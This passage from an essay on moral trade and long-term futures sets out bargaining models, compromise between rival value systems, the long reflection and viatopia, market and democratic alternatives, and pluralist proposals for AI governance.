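Ord also describes two people who plan to spend a Sunday on separate moral projects. They would achieve more together, but each thinks the other's project is not quite important enough to join. If the choice comes up every week, they can take turns. If it comes up once, they can toss a coin, or one can join the other's project if the other donates to a charity the joiner chooses. A mixture like this may be acceptable to both people even though neither joint project is by itself.

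For two projects that people can divide, there is a simple test. Suppose a share *x* of the region goes to bliss and a share *y* to study, and any remaining land stays as it is. If the whole region went to bliss, the hedonist would gain *G*ₕ and the scholar would lose *L*ₛ. If it all went to study, the scholar would gain *G*ₛ and the hedonist would lose *L*ₕ. Scores grow in proportion to area and add up. The hedonist is then better off when

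*G*ₕ*x* > *L*ₕ*y*,

and the scholar is better off when

*G*ₛ*y* > *L*ₛ*x*.

Both conditions hold when the ratio of bliss to study lies between two limits:

*L*ₕ/*G*ₕ < *x*/*y* < *G*ₛ/*L*ₛ.

There is room between the limits only if the product of the two gains exceeds the product of the two losses, or *G*ₕ*G*ₛ > *L*ₕ*L*ₛ. In the original example, both gains were 10 and both losses were 12, so the products were 100 and 144 and no division could help both people.

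Now suppose the two people dislike each other's projects much less than they like their own.

| Project | Hedonist | Scholar |
|---|---|---|
| Whole region to bliss | +60 | −20 |
| Whole region to study | −10 | +60 |

The product of the gains is 3,600 and the product of the losses is 200, so the condition holds easily. Splitting the region equally between the two projects gives the hedonist 30 − 5 = 25 points and the scholar 30 − 10 = 20. Both are better off than if they left the region alone. But the hedonist gets only 42 per cent of the points she would get if the whole region went to bliss, and the scholar only 33 per cent of his best score.

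They also have many divisions to choose from. If they use the whole region, devoting any share between a seventh and three-quarters of it to bliss makes both better off.

| Share for bliss | Hedonist | Scholar | How they might arrive at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 0 | 48.6 | The hedonist barely agrees |
| 45% | 21.3 | 24.3 | They maximise the product of their gains |
| 47% | 22.7 | 22.7 | Each gets the same percentage of their best score |
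| 50% | 25 | 20 | They divide the land equally |
| 75% | 42.5 | 0 | The scholar barely agrees |

The mathematician John Nash proposed the rule in the second row. One advantage is that multiplying one person's scores by ten doesn't change the result. The forum post *Gains from trade* objects that the product of two people's utilities has no meaning of its own. The three rules in the middle of the table give similar answers here, so two people who wanted to be fair could probably agree on one. But if either bargains hard, they have a lot to argue over, because the hedonist's score could be anything from 0 to 42.5.

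The gains also depend on what happens if the two don't agree, and the table assumes that the region then stays as it is. If they would instead toss a coin for the whole region, the hedonist would have an even chance of +60 or −10, which averages 25, and the scholar an even chance of −20 or +60, which averages 20. Dividing the land equally gives them the same scores. When values simply add up, a division is no better than a fair lottery, and it is better than a fight only if the fight would do some damage.

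### Compromise instead of a contest

Compromise can do better than a lottery when each side cares more about some parts of what it wants than about others. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two groups racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, which would let the winner decide the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to end wild animals' suffering, even if most habitats disappear. If each side has an even chance of winning and scores victory at 100 and defeat at 0, its expected score is 50.

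Suppose they agree instead to remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, such as insects that the larger animals don't depend on. Some copies of every ecosystem would remain. Tomasik suggests that both sides might value this guaranteed outcome at about 60, because the welfarists can remove most of the suffering without removing most of what the ecologists love.

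He doesn't expect such bargains to be fair. A side that would probably win a contest won't accept less than it expects from one, so the stronger side gets more. In his example of unequal power, the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning and the best available compromises follow the formula

*E* = 100 − *W*²/100,

where *E* is the ecologists' score and *W* the welfarists'. Without a deal, they expect 80 and 20. Nash's rule gives them about 89 and 33. Both gain, but the welfarists still get only a third of what they wanted, however good their arguments are.

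A colleague of the economist Robin Hanson asked on Econlib (2009) why every side should expect more from compromise when some may be especially good at conflict. Tomasik's example partly answers this objection, because the ecologists are better at conflict and still gain 9 points. The objection is stronger when one side is certain to win, because that side already expects 100 points and no compromise can offer it more.

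Some views also make their supporters prefer a gamble to a guaranteed share. Suppose someone thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half of all matter would be worth only a quarter as much to her as all of it, so she would rather toss a coin for everything. Tomasik thinks such people are rare.

Others may refuse to bargain about their principles at all. Räikkä reports that Martin Golding, Joseph Carens and Søren Holm each doubted that compromise can settle conflicts of principle as it settles conflicts of interest. Tomasik mentions related research on *sacred values*, which people think it wrong to trade for money. Offering money for them can make people less willing to give way, but people are more willing to trade one sacred value for another. The scholar might reject any payment for allowing a district of ignorant bliss, but allow it if the hedonist agreed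 to preserve every library in the world.

### A thousand times as much to share

Tomasik's two groups gain by giving up what they care about least. The engineer Eric Drexler argued that growth could have a similar effect on people who all want the same resources. In his talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), he compared an economy that grows by half with one that grows a thousandfold, as he thought advanced AI might allow. He assumed that utility rises with the logarithm of resources, so each doubling adds the same utility.

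Suppose two parties start with half a unit each. If the total grows to 1.5 and one party takes 90 per cent of it, the other is left with 0.15, much poorer than before. If the total grows to 1,000 with the same split, the other party gets 100 units, two hundred times what it had. Drexler added that trying to take nearly everything would provoke resistance, and that the extra gain would not be worth the risk.

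A small calculation shows how strong this argument is. Suppose a party can accept half of the new total or try to take 90 per cent, and that if it fails, it gets none of the growth and stays at half a unit. The table shows how likely failure must be before accepting half is the better choice.

| Total resources afterwards | Logarithmic utility | Linear utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 59% | 71% |
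| 1,000 times as much | 8% | 44% |

With logarithmic utility, an 8 per cent risk of failure is enough to make sharing attractive after a thousandfold expansion. With linear utility, the risk has to be 44 per cent, and further growth would hardly lower that threshold. So Drexler's argument works well for people who want a comfortable life, but much less well for those with linear utility.

Even with logarithmic utility, having a 90 per cent share instead of 50 is worth as much after the expansion as before it. The difference looks small only beside the far larger gain that both parties are about to receive. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), a written version of the argument, Drexler accepts that this matters. Most people would care much more about doubling an income of $100,000 than about doubling one of $100 million, and he says his argument needs them to judge the whole expansion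 as one step from their present position. If they could reopen the division later, when the new wealth had become ordinary, the temptation to take more might return.

Drexler also measures success against the present, and wants futures in which almost everyone is better off than now. In his talk, he imagined billionaires building starships while the poorest people had only orbital spacecraft. Both groups would be much better off, but the hedonist and the scholar could still compare this future with what each might have had. As Drexler says, it also would not satisfy people who want power over others.

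### One galaxy for one view and the rest for another

The most promising bargains are between people whose ideals require very different amounts of resources. Forethought imagines that most people would be almost fully satisfied by a common-sense utopia and that a smaller group wants as much total wellbeing as possible. If the first group got the Milky Way and the second got every other galaxy within reach, each would have nearly everything it wanted.

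Suppose the group with the satiable view has only a 1 per cent chance of winning a contest for all 20 billion reachable galaxies, and gets nothing if it loses. The deal gives it one galaxy, which raises its expected result from 1 per cent of its best outcome to nearly 100 per cent. The group with the linear view gains less, because it could already expect 99 per cent of its best outcome, but it also does better by getting all but one galaxy.

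This works only if the first group doesn't mind what happens in the other galaxies. If its members believe that ignorant bliss is bad wherever it occurs, they will see the deal much as the scholar saw the 99 blissful communities, but with billions of galaxies instead. A group can want few resources for itself and still object strongly to how others use theirs.

Trade can also help if the linear group starts with very little, provided it has something the others want. Forethought lists several differences between groups that would remain in a technologically advanced society. Some groups may especially value our own solar system. Some may want benefits soon, for people now alive, while others are happy to wait or may accept the risk that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. A patient group could therefore trade what it owns nearby for remote galaxies that the others hardly value.

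### Why two linear views gain less

If both views are linear, neither can be satisfied with a small share of resources, but their holders may still gain by trading different kinds of resources. In Tomasik's example, one group wants to make paperclips and needs planets rich in iron and carbon, while another wants to run simulated happy lives and needs energy from stars. Suppose there are 50 planets and 50 stars. The paperclip makers get 3 points from each planet and 1 from each star, and the other group gets the reverse. If they split everything equally, each group gets 100 points out of a possible 200. If the paperclip makers take all the planets and the other group takes all the stars, each gets 150.

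The gain from 50 to 75 per cent is considerable, but it depends on the two groups needing different things. If each group got as much from planets as from stars, no exchange would raise both scores, and they would stay at 50 per cent.

They might instead find a hybrid good, which serves both views with the same resources. Tomasik's example is a staple with room for paperclips inside. Suppose a paperclip maker and a staple maker divide 300 units of material in proportion to their power and make 200 paperclips and 100 staples. They then discover a design that fits half a paperclip's worth of value into every staple without using more material. They could keep the old division and have the equivalent of 250 paperclips with 100 staples. Or they could use 200 units for staples and have 200 staples and still the equivalent of 200 paperclips. The discovery improves the range of outcomes, and it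 also improves the staple maker's bargaining position, because she can refuse to use the new design unless she gets more material.

When two linear views have equal resources, a hybrid is better than an equal division only if it achieves more than half as much as the best specialised use on each view. A society that achieved 30 per cent of the possible bliss and 30 per cent of the possible wisdom would be worse, by both standards, than two separate societies that each used half the resources to pursue one of them, which would achieve 50 per cent of each. Forethought doubts that many hybrids would achieve more than half on both views.

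Similar views may gain less from trade than dissimilar ones. Forethought gives the example of Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob want the same temples, and neither sees any use in a service for both gods. Either could gain more by trading with Claudia, who might let them build temples in towns if they protected a forest they had no plans for.

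This doesn't mean that people should prefer to share a world with those who disagree with them most. Annie might gain nothing from trading with another follower of her god, but only because they already want the same thing. The difficult cases are those where people value the same resources but disagree completely about how to use them. Two classical utilitarians who disagree about which experiences are best could be in this position, since both want every galaxy and each may think the other's favourite experience is almost worthless.

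### When the bargain takes place

The terms of a bargain may depend on when people make it. Forethought notes that if people bargained now, many could get most of what they want from goods whose value to them falls quickly as they get more, such as ordinary comforts. Once they are very rich, they will already have these goods, and their remaining wants may be linear, meaning that each additional unit is worth as much to them as the last.

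For example, suppose a woman would get 90 points from a long and comfortable life and 1 point from each of 10 distant galaxies. If she is poor today, she could trade her claim to all ten galaxies for that life and have 90 of a possible 100 points. If she waits until everyone is comfortable, a buyer can no longer offer her anything worth that much, only other galaxies.

An early bargain makes agreement easier, partly because poor people will sell for a low price. This counts in its favour only if one cares more about reaching an agreement than about its terms. Bargaining early also helps because people don't yet know what they would value after long reflection, so they might accept a fair procedure that they would reject once they knew it would go against them.

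Distance is another reason not to wait. Tomasik considers a congress for the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies about 110 million light-years across. Representatives from the edge would take 55 million years to reach the centre at the speed of light, and their decisions would take as long to travel back. Checking that the inhabitants of a distant galaxy had kept their promises would be harder still. He concludes that the easiest time to divide the reachable universe is before anyone sets out to settle it, but he doubts that settlers would keep the same values for billions of years.

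### What could undo the gains

Forethought expects advanced AI to remove some of the obstacles Ord described. Contracts could become impossible to break, and huge numbers of AI delegates could search for deals at little cost, but other obstacles would remain.

People can trade only if they have some power to trade with. Suppose one person in a thousand holds a certain view and a randomly selected group comes to control the future. A group of 10,000 would almost certainly include at least one person who holds the view. The chance is 63 per cent for a group of 1,000 and about 1 per cent for a group of 10. The people who seize power wouldn't be a random selection, but many views would have no representative in a group of ten however it was chosen.

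Even when power is widely shared, a majority can forbid something it barely cares about but that matters greatly to a minority. Forethought's example is the ban on psychedelic drugs in most rich countries. These drugs arguably do little harm to society, and some people value them highly. A minority might win permission by supporting the majority on other issues, as small parties do when they hold the balance of power, but only if the rules allow such deals. Voters could similarly rule out a future that some people consider ideal because most voters find it slightly distasteful.

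Threats are a more serious danger because they let one party exploit a difference in values. It can commit itself to making the world worse by the other party's standards unless it receives concessions. The other party then loses whether it gives in or refuses, whereas in ordinary trade either side can walk away no worse off than before.

Carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the value of the future. Suppose 1 per cent of all resources go to making things as bad as possible according to some view. If bad things count as much as good ones on that view, the future loses only 2 per cent of its value, since 99 units of good minus 1 of bad leaves 98 out of a possible 100. If bad things count a hundred times as much, the total is 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than nothing. Forethought thinks it worth trying hard to prevent such threats, even if doing so has drawbacks. It is unsure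 whether any legal system could prevent them reliably, because existing laws against blackmail and extortion don't cover every threat of this kind.

If people could prevent such threats, Forethought expects that trade would allow a mostly-great future on most of the views it considers, though not on linear ones. A linear view's prospects would then depend mainly on how many resources its supporters control before trading. Forethought roughly guesses that altruists' share of people with linear preferences of any kind, including selfish ones, will be about ten times their share of the population. If so, and if wealth is equal, about one person in twenty would have to be an altruist for altruists to start with half of the resources that people with linear views divide among themselves. The altruists would also have to agree about what is best.

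### MacAskill's estimates

In *What We Owe The Future* (2022), William MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it might be. He later raised this to nearly 10 per cent because of some of the arguments about convergence and trade. After studying them in more depth, he lowered it slightly, to between 5 and 10 per cent.

These figures are his judgement, and no measurements confirm them. They are also averages, so the same figure can describe very different expectations. An expected value of 7 per cent could mean a 7 per cent chance of the best future, with every other future almost worthless. It could also mean that humanity is certain to achieve 7 per cent of what is possible, perhaps because fourteen linear views of equal power divide the galaxies among themselves and each regards the others' shares as wasted.

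## Aiming at an intermediate state, 2020 to 2026

The bargains described so far divide the future among views that people hold now. If people don't yet know what they would want after more thought, they could put off the choice and agree only on how to prepare for it.

### From the long reflection to viatopia

Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe The Future* (2022), proposed a *long reflection*. Humanity would first make extinction and other permanent disasters very unlikely, then keep its options open and take as long as it needed to work out what kind of future is best. Hedonists and scholars would only have to agree beforehand that they should survive and keep talking.

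MacAskill later proposed a more general idea in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). A *viatopia* is a temporary stage at which society is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. The long reflection is one proposal for what a viatopia might look like. MacAskill compares people today to a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life but knows that a good education will give her more choices, and to lost travellers who climb to higher ground before deciding which way to go.

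He builds on John Rawls's term *primary goods*, meaning things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. A society might have similar goods, useful whatever future its people are aiming for. MacAskill suggests material abundance, scientific knowledge and technology, the ability to avoid war, the ability to gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds some conditions that would help a society choose well:

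- A wide variety of futures remains possible.
- People can reflect on their values and want to.
- Better arguments win out over time when people deliberate together.
- Decision procedures help people to realise what they value.
- Nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

MacAskill contrasts aiming at an intermediate state with utopian planning, which he thinks has a bad record. Past generations were confident about ideals that now look dystopian, and he expects our descendants to think the same of ours. He also contrasts it with Popper's piecemeal reform, which the futurist Kevin Kelly calls *protopianism*. He objects that piecemeal reform offers no way to choose which problem to tackle first when many huge ones arrive at once, as he expects to happen with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain. People could hurry towards superintelligence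 to cure diseases sooner, or slow down and first become wiser and better at coordinating. Someone who always tackles the most urgent problem might hurry, even if that left society in a worse position afterwards.

The two approaches would often lead to the same actions, since a piecemeal reformer also wants less poverty and fewer wars. They differ when a quick gain prevents something better, as Dora's reform might have done.

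MacAskill called the essay the first in a series and said later essays would discuss in concrete terms what a viatopia might look like. By late November 2026, Forethought's newsletter had published no second essay under that name.

### Who gains by waiting

A viatopia is a shared goal only if people of nearly every view consider it an improvement. Suppose four groups of equal power could fight over the future now. The fight would have a 40 per cent chance of destroying everything. Otherwise, each group would be equally likely to win, so each would have a 15 per cent chance of getting its ideal. If they waited, they would avoid that disaster, and one group's ideal would prevail after long deliberation. The chances in the last column are invented.

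| Group | Its ideal | Chance if they fight | Chance if they wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholars | Knowledge and achievement | 15% | 50% |
| Hedonists | As much bliss as possible | 15% | 30% |
| Preservationists | A cosmos that people leave untouched | 15% | 15% |
| Traditionalists | A way of life that never changes | 15% | 5% |

Waiting raises the chance of achieving somebody's ideal from 60 to 100 per cent, but it makes the traditionalists worse off. They would agree to wait only if the fight had more than an 80 per cent chance of destroying everything, or if the others offered them something, such as a valley where nobody would disturb them. Waiting comes closer to being a shared goal as the fight becomes more dangerous.

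The traditionalists have good reason to expect a low chance. A viatopia encourages people to question their values, and a tradition that treats some questions as closed may not survive that questioning. The traditionalists would then lose what they care about during the wait, whatever the others decided at the end.

Preservationists get roughly what they want as long as everyone holds off on settling other star systems. But they want the protection to be permanent, and a permanent ban on settlement would close an option that others want to keep. During the wait, society would also be acquiring the wealth and technology for the settlement that preservationists fear.

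People who want to expand into space soon would lose different amounts by waiting, depending on why they want to expand. The expansion of the universe gradually carries distant galaxies out of reach. If humanity loses four of the 20 billion reachable galaxies every year, ten thousand years of reflection would forfeit 40,000 galaxies, or 0.0002 per cent of the total. On a linear view, where value is proportional to the number of galaxies, the delay is worthwhile if reflection improves the use of the remaining galaxies by more than about two parts in a million. But a woman who wants to visit another star, or wants her children to, will never get that if the reflection outlasts them.

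The hedonist and the scholar would feel differently about the wait itself. A society that spends thousands of years debating what makes a good life is already close to the scholar's ideal, while the hedonist would see billions of people missing out on bliss they could already have.

### How the rules affect the result

People who agree to deliberate must also agree on a procedure, and different procedures can produce different winners. For example, when Ada, Ben and Cora ranked several possible societies, most of them preferred X to Y, most preferred Y to D, and most preferred D to X. If they vote on two of these societies and then compare the winner with the third, the third always wins, so the result depends on which two they vote on first.

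| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X or Y | X | X or D | D |
| Y or D | Y | Y or X | X |
| D or X | D | D or Y | Y |

Each order leads to a different choice, although nobody has changed their mind. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the outcome.

They could instead require everyone's consent before making any change. If they already live in D, Cora's favourite, they will stay there for as long as she refuses to leave. Similarly, if settling space required everyone's consent, a few determined preservationists could get their ideal by keeping the cosmos untouched for ever, even though requiring consent before any irreversible step may look like the most cautious way to keep options open.

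In practice, MacAskill's condition that better arguments should win also favors views that people can defend in words. This puts some hedonists at a disadvantage, because they think that people have to feel bliss to understand its value.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter proposed a viatopia "all the way down", a society that never settles on a final answer and stays open to a better one. This would remove the danger of making a wrong answer permanent. It would suit a hedonist fairly well if people could use galaxies for bliss now and change the use later. But traditionalists and preservationists want some things to be permanent, so a society that rules this out has in effect decided against them.

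Some procedures may still be less biased than others. A group that doesn't know whether it will win has a reason to prefer rules that let the losers reopen the question.

### Whether people could wait long enough

Other readers doubted that people would have the time or the will for a long reflection. One asked how the companies building AI and the people it might replace would reach agreement before anyone made irreversible changes. Another objected to the word "we", arguing that if people could have a productive discussion about where to go, they would have had it already.

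This last objection is too strong, because people sometimes agree to postpone a dispute that they can't settle. In the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, countries with conflicting claims to the continent put those claims on hold. But a voluntary wait is fragile when any one of many groups can end it. Suppose a thousand groups could each launch a settlement mission, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in any year. The chance that all of them wait is 37 per cent over ten years and about 1 in 22,000 over a century.

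An early lead in space might not let one actor shut out everyone else. In *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (2026), written for Forethought, Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse estimate that a leader could add about 5 to 7 per cent to the cost of a rival's trillion-dollar space industry by taking the best orbits and lunar sites. A leader could also try to shoot down rivals' rockets with space-based interceptors, which would cost roughly $150 billion to $390 billion to set up. They give an 85 per cent chance that growth in space brings the first mover a large lead that others could still recover from, a 5 per cent chance that shutting rivals out brings complete domination, and a 10 per cent chance that power in space reflects power on Earth.

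These judgements are about technology that doesn't yet exist. If they are roughly right, those who wait would usually keep most of their options, but a 5 per cent chance of losing nearly all of them is a strong reason not to be the only one waiting.

AI might shorten the wait by doing some of the thinking. A reader of the newsletter asked whether a safe superintelligence would be far better suited to these questions than humans. Stefan Torges argues in *How long is the long reflection?* (2026), another essay for Forethought, that AI "can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming".

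The scholar could ask an AI to simulate a thousand years of his reflection and report what he decides. If several simulations disagree, he needs a rule for combining their answers, and he could reflect for a long time on which rule to use. If they all agree, he learns what he would eventually think, but not whether he should defer to that future self now. Torges compares deferring to letting a friend make all of one's decisions, when the friend may be wiser but is still someone else.

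Torges also argues that a prediction cannot make the choice for him. There are three possibilities:

- Exactly one prediction would still be true after the scholar heard it. Either he would have made that choice anyway, or hearing the prediction causes him to make it.
- No prediction would still be true, perhaps because he defies whatever he hears.
- Several predictions would each come true if he heard them. The AI then makes his choice by deciding which one to tell him.

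Torges thinks a prediction doesn't really help someone who would have made the same choice anyway. But it could save the scholar a great deal of time, as the answers at the back of a textbook do. He might not understand the answer and would have to trust the AI. The reflection could be short for people willing to trust it, but those who insisted on thinking for themselves would still need a long one.

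### Markets and elections instead

In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that market economies under democratic government are the best way to navigate the far future. Markets gather information, allocate goods efficiently and encourage innovation. Democracies can provide public goods, redistribute wealth peacefully, correct errors and accommodate reasonable disagreement. Salib and Goldstein think writers on the long-term future underestimate how often these institutions have helped societies avoid predicted crises.

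They call viatopia and the long reflection "faint-heartedly liberal" because both sound liberal in the abstract but could become illiberal in practice. To make the thousand groups all wait for a century, for example, somebody would have to watch every group and be able to stop any that tried to leave, and anyone with that much power might be able to choose the future alone.

However, markets are not neutral between ideals either. Economists have proved that under ideal conditions, a competitive market reaches an outcome where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off, but one side may still get very little of what it wants. If the hedonist starts with 99 galaxies and the scholar with one, they may have nothing to trade, and the scholar gets a hundredth of what he wanted. Taxes and transfers, which Salib and Goldstein would use to deal with inequality, could give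 him more, but voters would then be deciding how much of each ideal to realise.

Economists often recommend regulating an activity by taxing it according to the harm it does to others. A preservationist thinks that settling an empty galaxy does enormous harm, and a hedonist thinks it does none, so a legislature can't set the tax without taking a position on their disagreement.

In a conversation for Forethought's podcast, Salib and Goldstein suggested that property auctions might work better in space than dividing resources equally. Preservationists could try to outbid developers. Suppose 1,000 preservationists each value an untouched galaxy at 10 units, and a developer offers 5,000. Together the preservationists value it at 10,000, but each can enjoy the result without contributing, so each would like the others to pay. The developer may well win even though the preservationists value the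 untouched galaxy at twice the developer's offer. This puts people who care about how the whole universe looks at a disadvantage compared with people who want a private share.

The two authors also acknowledged that advanced AI could make autocracy more competitive. A ruler with loyal AI officials and soldiers would no longer need the support of other people. Their proposal, like MacAskill's, thus depends on preventing a small group from taking control.

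### People who do not want to explore

In *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill was especially worried about *lock-in*, an event after which a feature of the future can no longer be changed. If some set of values was going to become permanent, he hoped it would be open-minded and morally exploratory. He thought it would be even better to remove the risk of lock-in and assure everyone it was gone, so that no one would race to impose their values first.

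In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2023) replied that preserving many values differs from accepting deep and lasting moral disagreement. Accepting such disagreement, he argued, means at least tolerating people who are close-minded or unwilling to take moral risks. He also objected that MacAskill and his movement were acting as humanity's legislators without anyone's consent.

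Schliesser draws on the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who thinks people have a basic interest in not being forced into ends they find repugnant, and that this matters more than choosing their own ends. On this account, a traditionalist may have little use for a wide range of possible futures. She mainly wants to avoid taking part in things her conscience forbids, such as human enhancement. Schliesser expects indignation and political resistance if people like her feel that the planners have ignored them.

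A viatopia could let such communities opt out of the deliberation. That would protect their way of life, but they might still pay taxes for projects they consider wicked, and they would have no say in a decision that affects everyone. Schliesser acknowledges that MacAskill means well and proposes nothing illegal. In MacAskill's defence, doing nothing might let whoever moved first decide the future, so it would not give everyone an equal say.

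MacAskill's later essay strengthens part of the objection. One of his conditions for a viatopia is that nobody can easily overturn its structures. A society that met this condition would protect open inquiry from people who wanted to end it, and for them this would be a kind of lock-in.

One of Schliesser's readers found the worry about lock-in implausible because it assumes that society is malleable now but that its values will soon be fixed for millions of years. If this reader is right, a mistaken ideal would probably not last, and people would have less reason to delay choosing an ideal.

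### Living together without converging

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, propose managing without agreement rather than just postponing it. Their paper, *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, is about how AI systems should behave among people with different norms. They reject what they call the *Axiom of Rational Convergence*, the idea that under ideal conditions rational people would eventually agree on a single ethics. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry.

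The paper's title comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a very large quilt of many colours. The patches are communities with their own norms, and the stitches are courts, legislatures, customs of negotiation and habits of compromise. These institutions and practices can work even when people disagree with the result. Someone may obey a ruling because she thinks the judge had the authority to make it, because the police will enforce it, because the system benefits her, or out of habit.

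Leibo and colleagues therefore replace the question of how to align AI with human values with "How can we live together?" They propose four principles:

| Principle | What it could mean for an AI system |
|---|---|
| Contextual grounding | It is blunt where people take bluntness for honesty, and indirect where they find it rude |
| Community customisation | Each community can adjust it to local norms |
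| Continual adaptation | It changes as the norms change |
| Polycentric governance | Several overlapping authorities make the rules, not one |

They also give a reason to be careful about revising norms by argument alone. A society punishes people for breaking its rules, whether those rules are essential to cooperation or arbitrary, so its members often can't tell which rules matter. A long reflection might persuade people to abandon a practice they could not justify but had relied on.

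The comparison with geometry is imperfect because mathematicians can choose their axioms, while whether people would come to agree is a question of fact. The case for either answer is incomplete, and Leibo and colleagues say the question needs empirical study. As evidence, they cite disagreements that persist despite more education, information and time to think, but no one has had the thousands of years that a long reflection might allow.

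Their proposal doesn't depend on whether people will eventually agree. If they will, institutions for living together will do them little harm in the meantime, and if they won't, they will need such institutions permanently. A supporter of the long reflection could accept this and still worry that communities would use their autonomy to shield their children from other views, which would slow any convergence.

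When the norms of two patches conflict, an institution also has to decide which patch must give way. Leibo and colleagues include the federal enforcement of school desegregation in the United States among their examples of stability through coercion. The government was right to end a practice that many white communities considered part of their way of life, but it could not have been neutral between those communities and the Black families whose children they had excluded.

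The hedonist and the scholar could use the courts and customs of such a society to share the region peacefully. But their larger disagreement is about what to do with uninhabited galaxies. A peaceful, varied society that never left the solar system would have worked out how to live together. People with satiable views might be content with that, and preservationists might be delighted, but anyone with a linear view would think humanity had wasted nearly everything within its reach.
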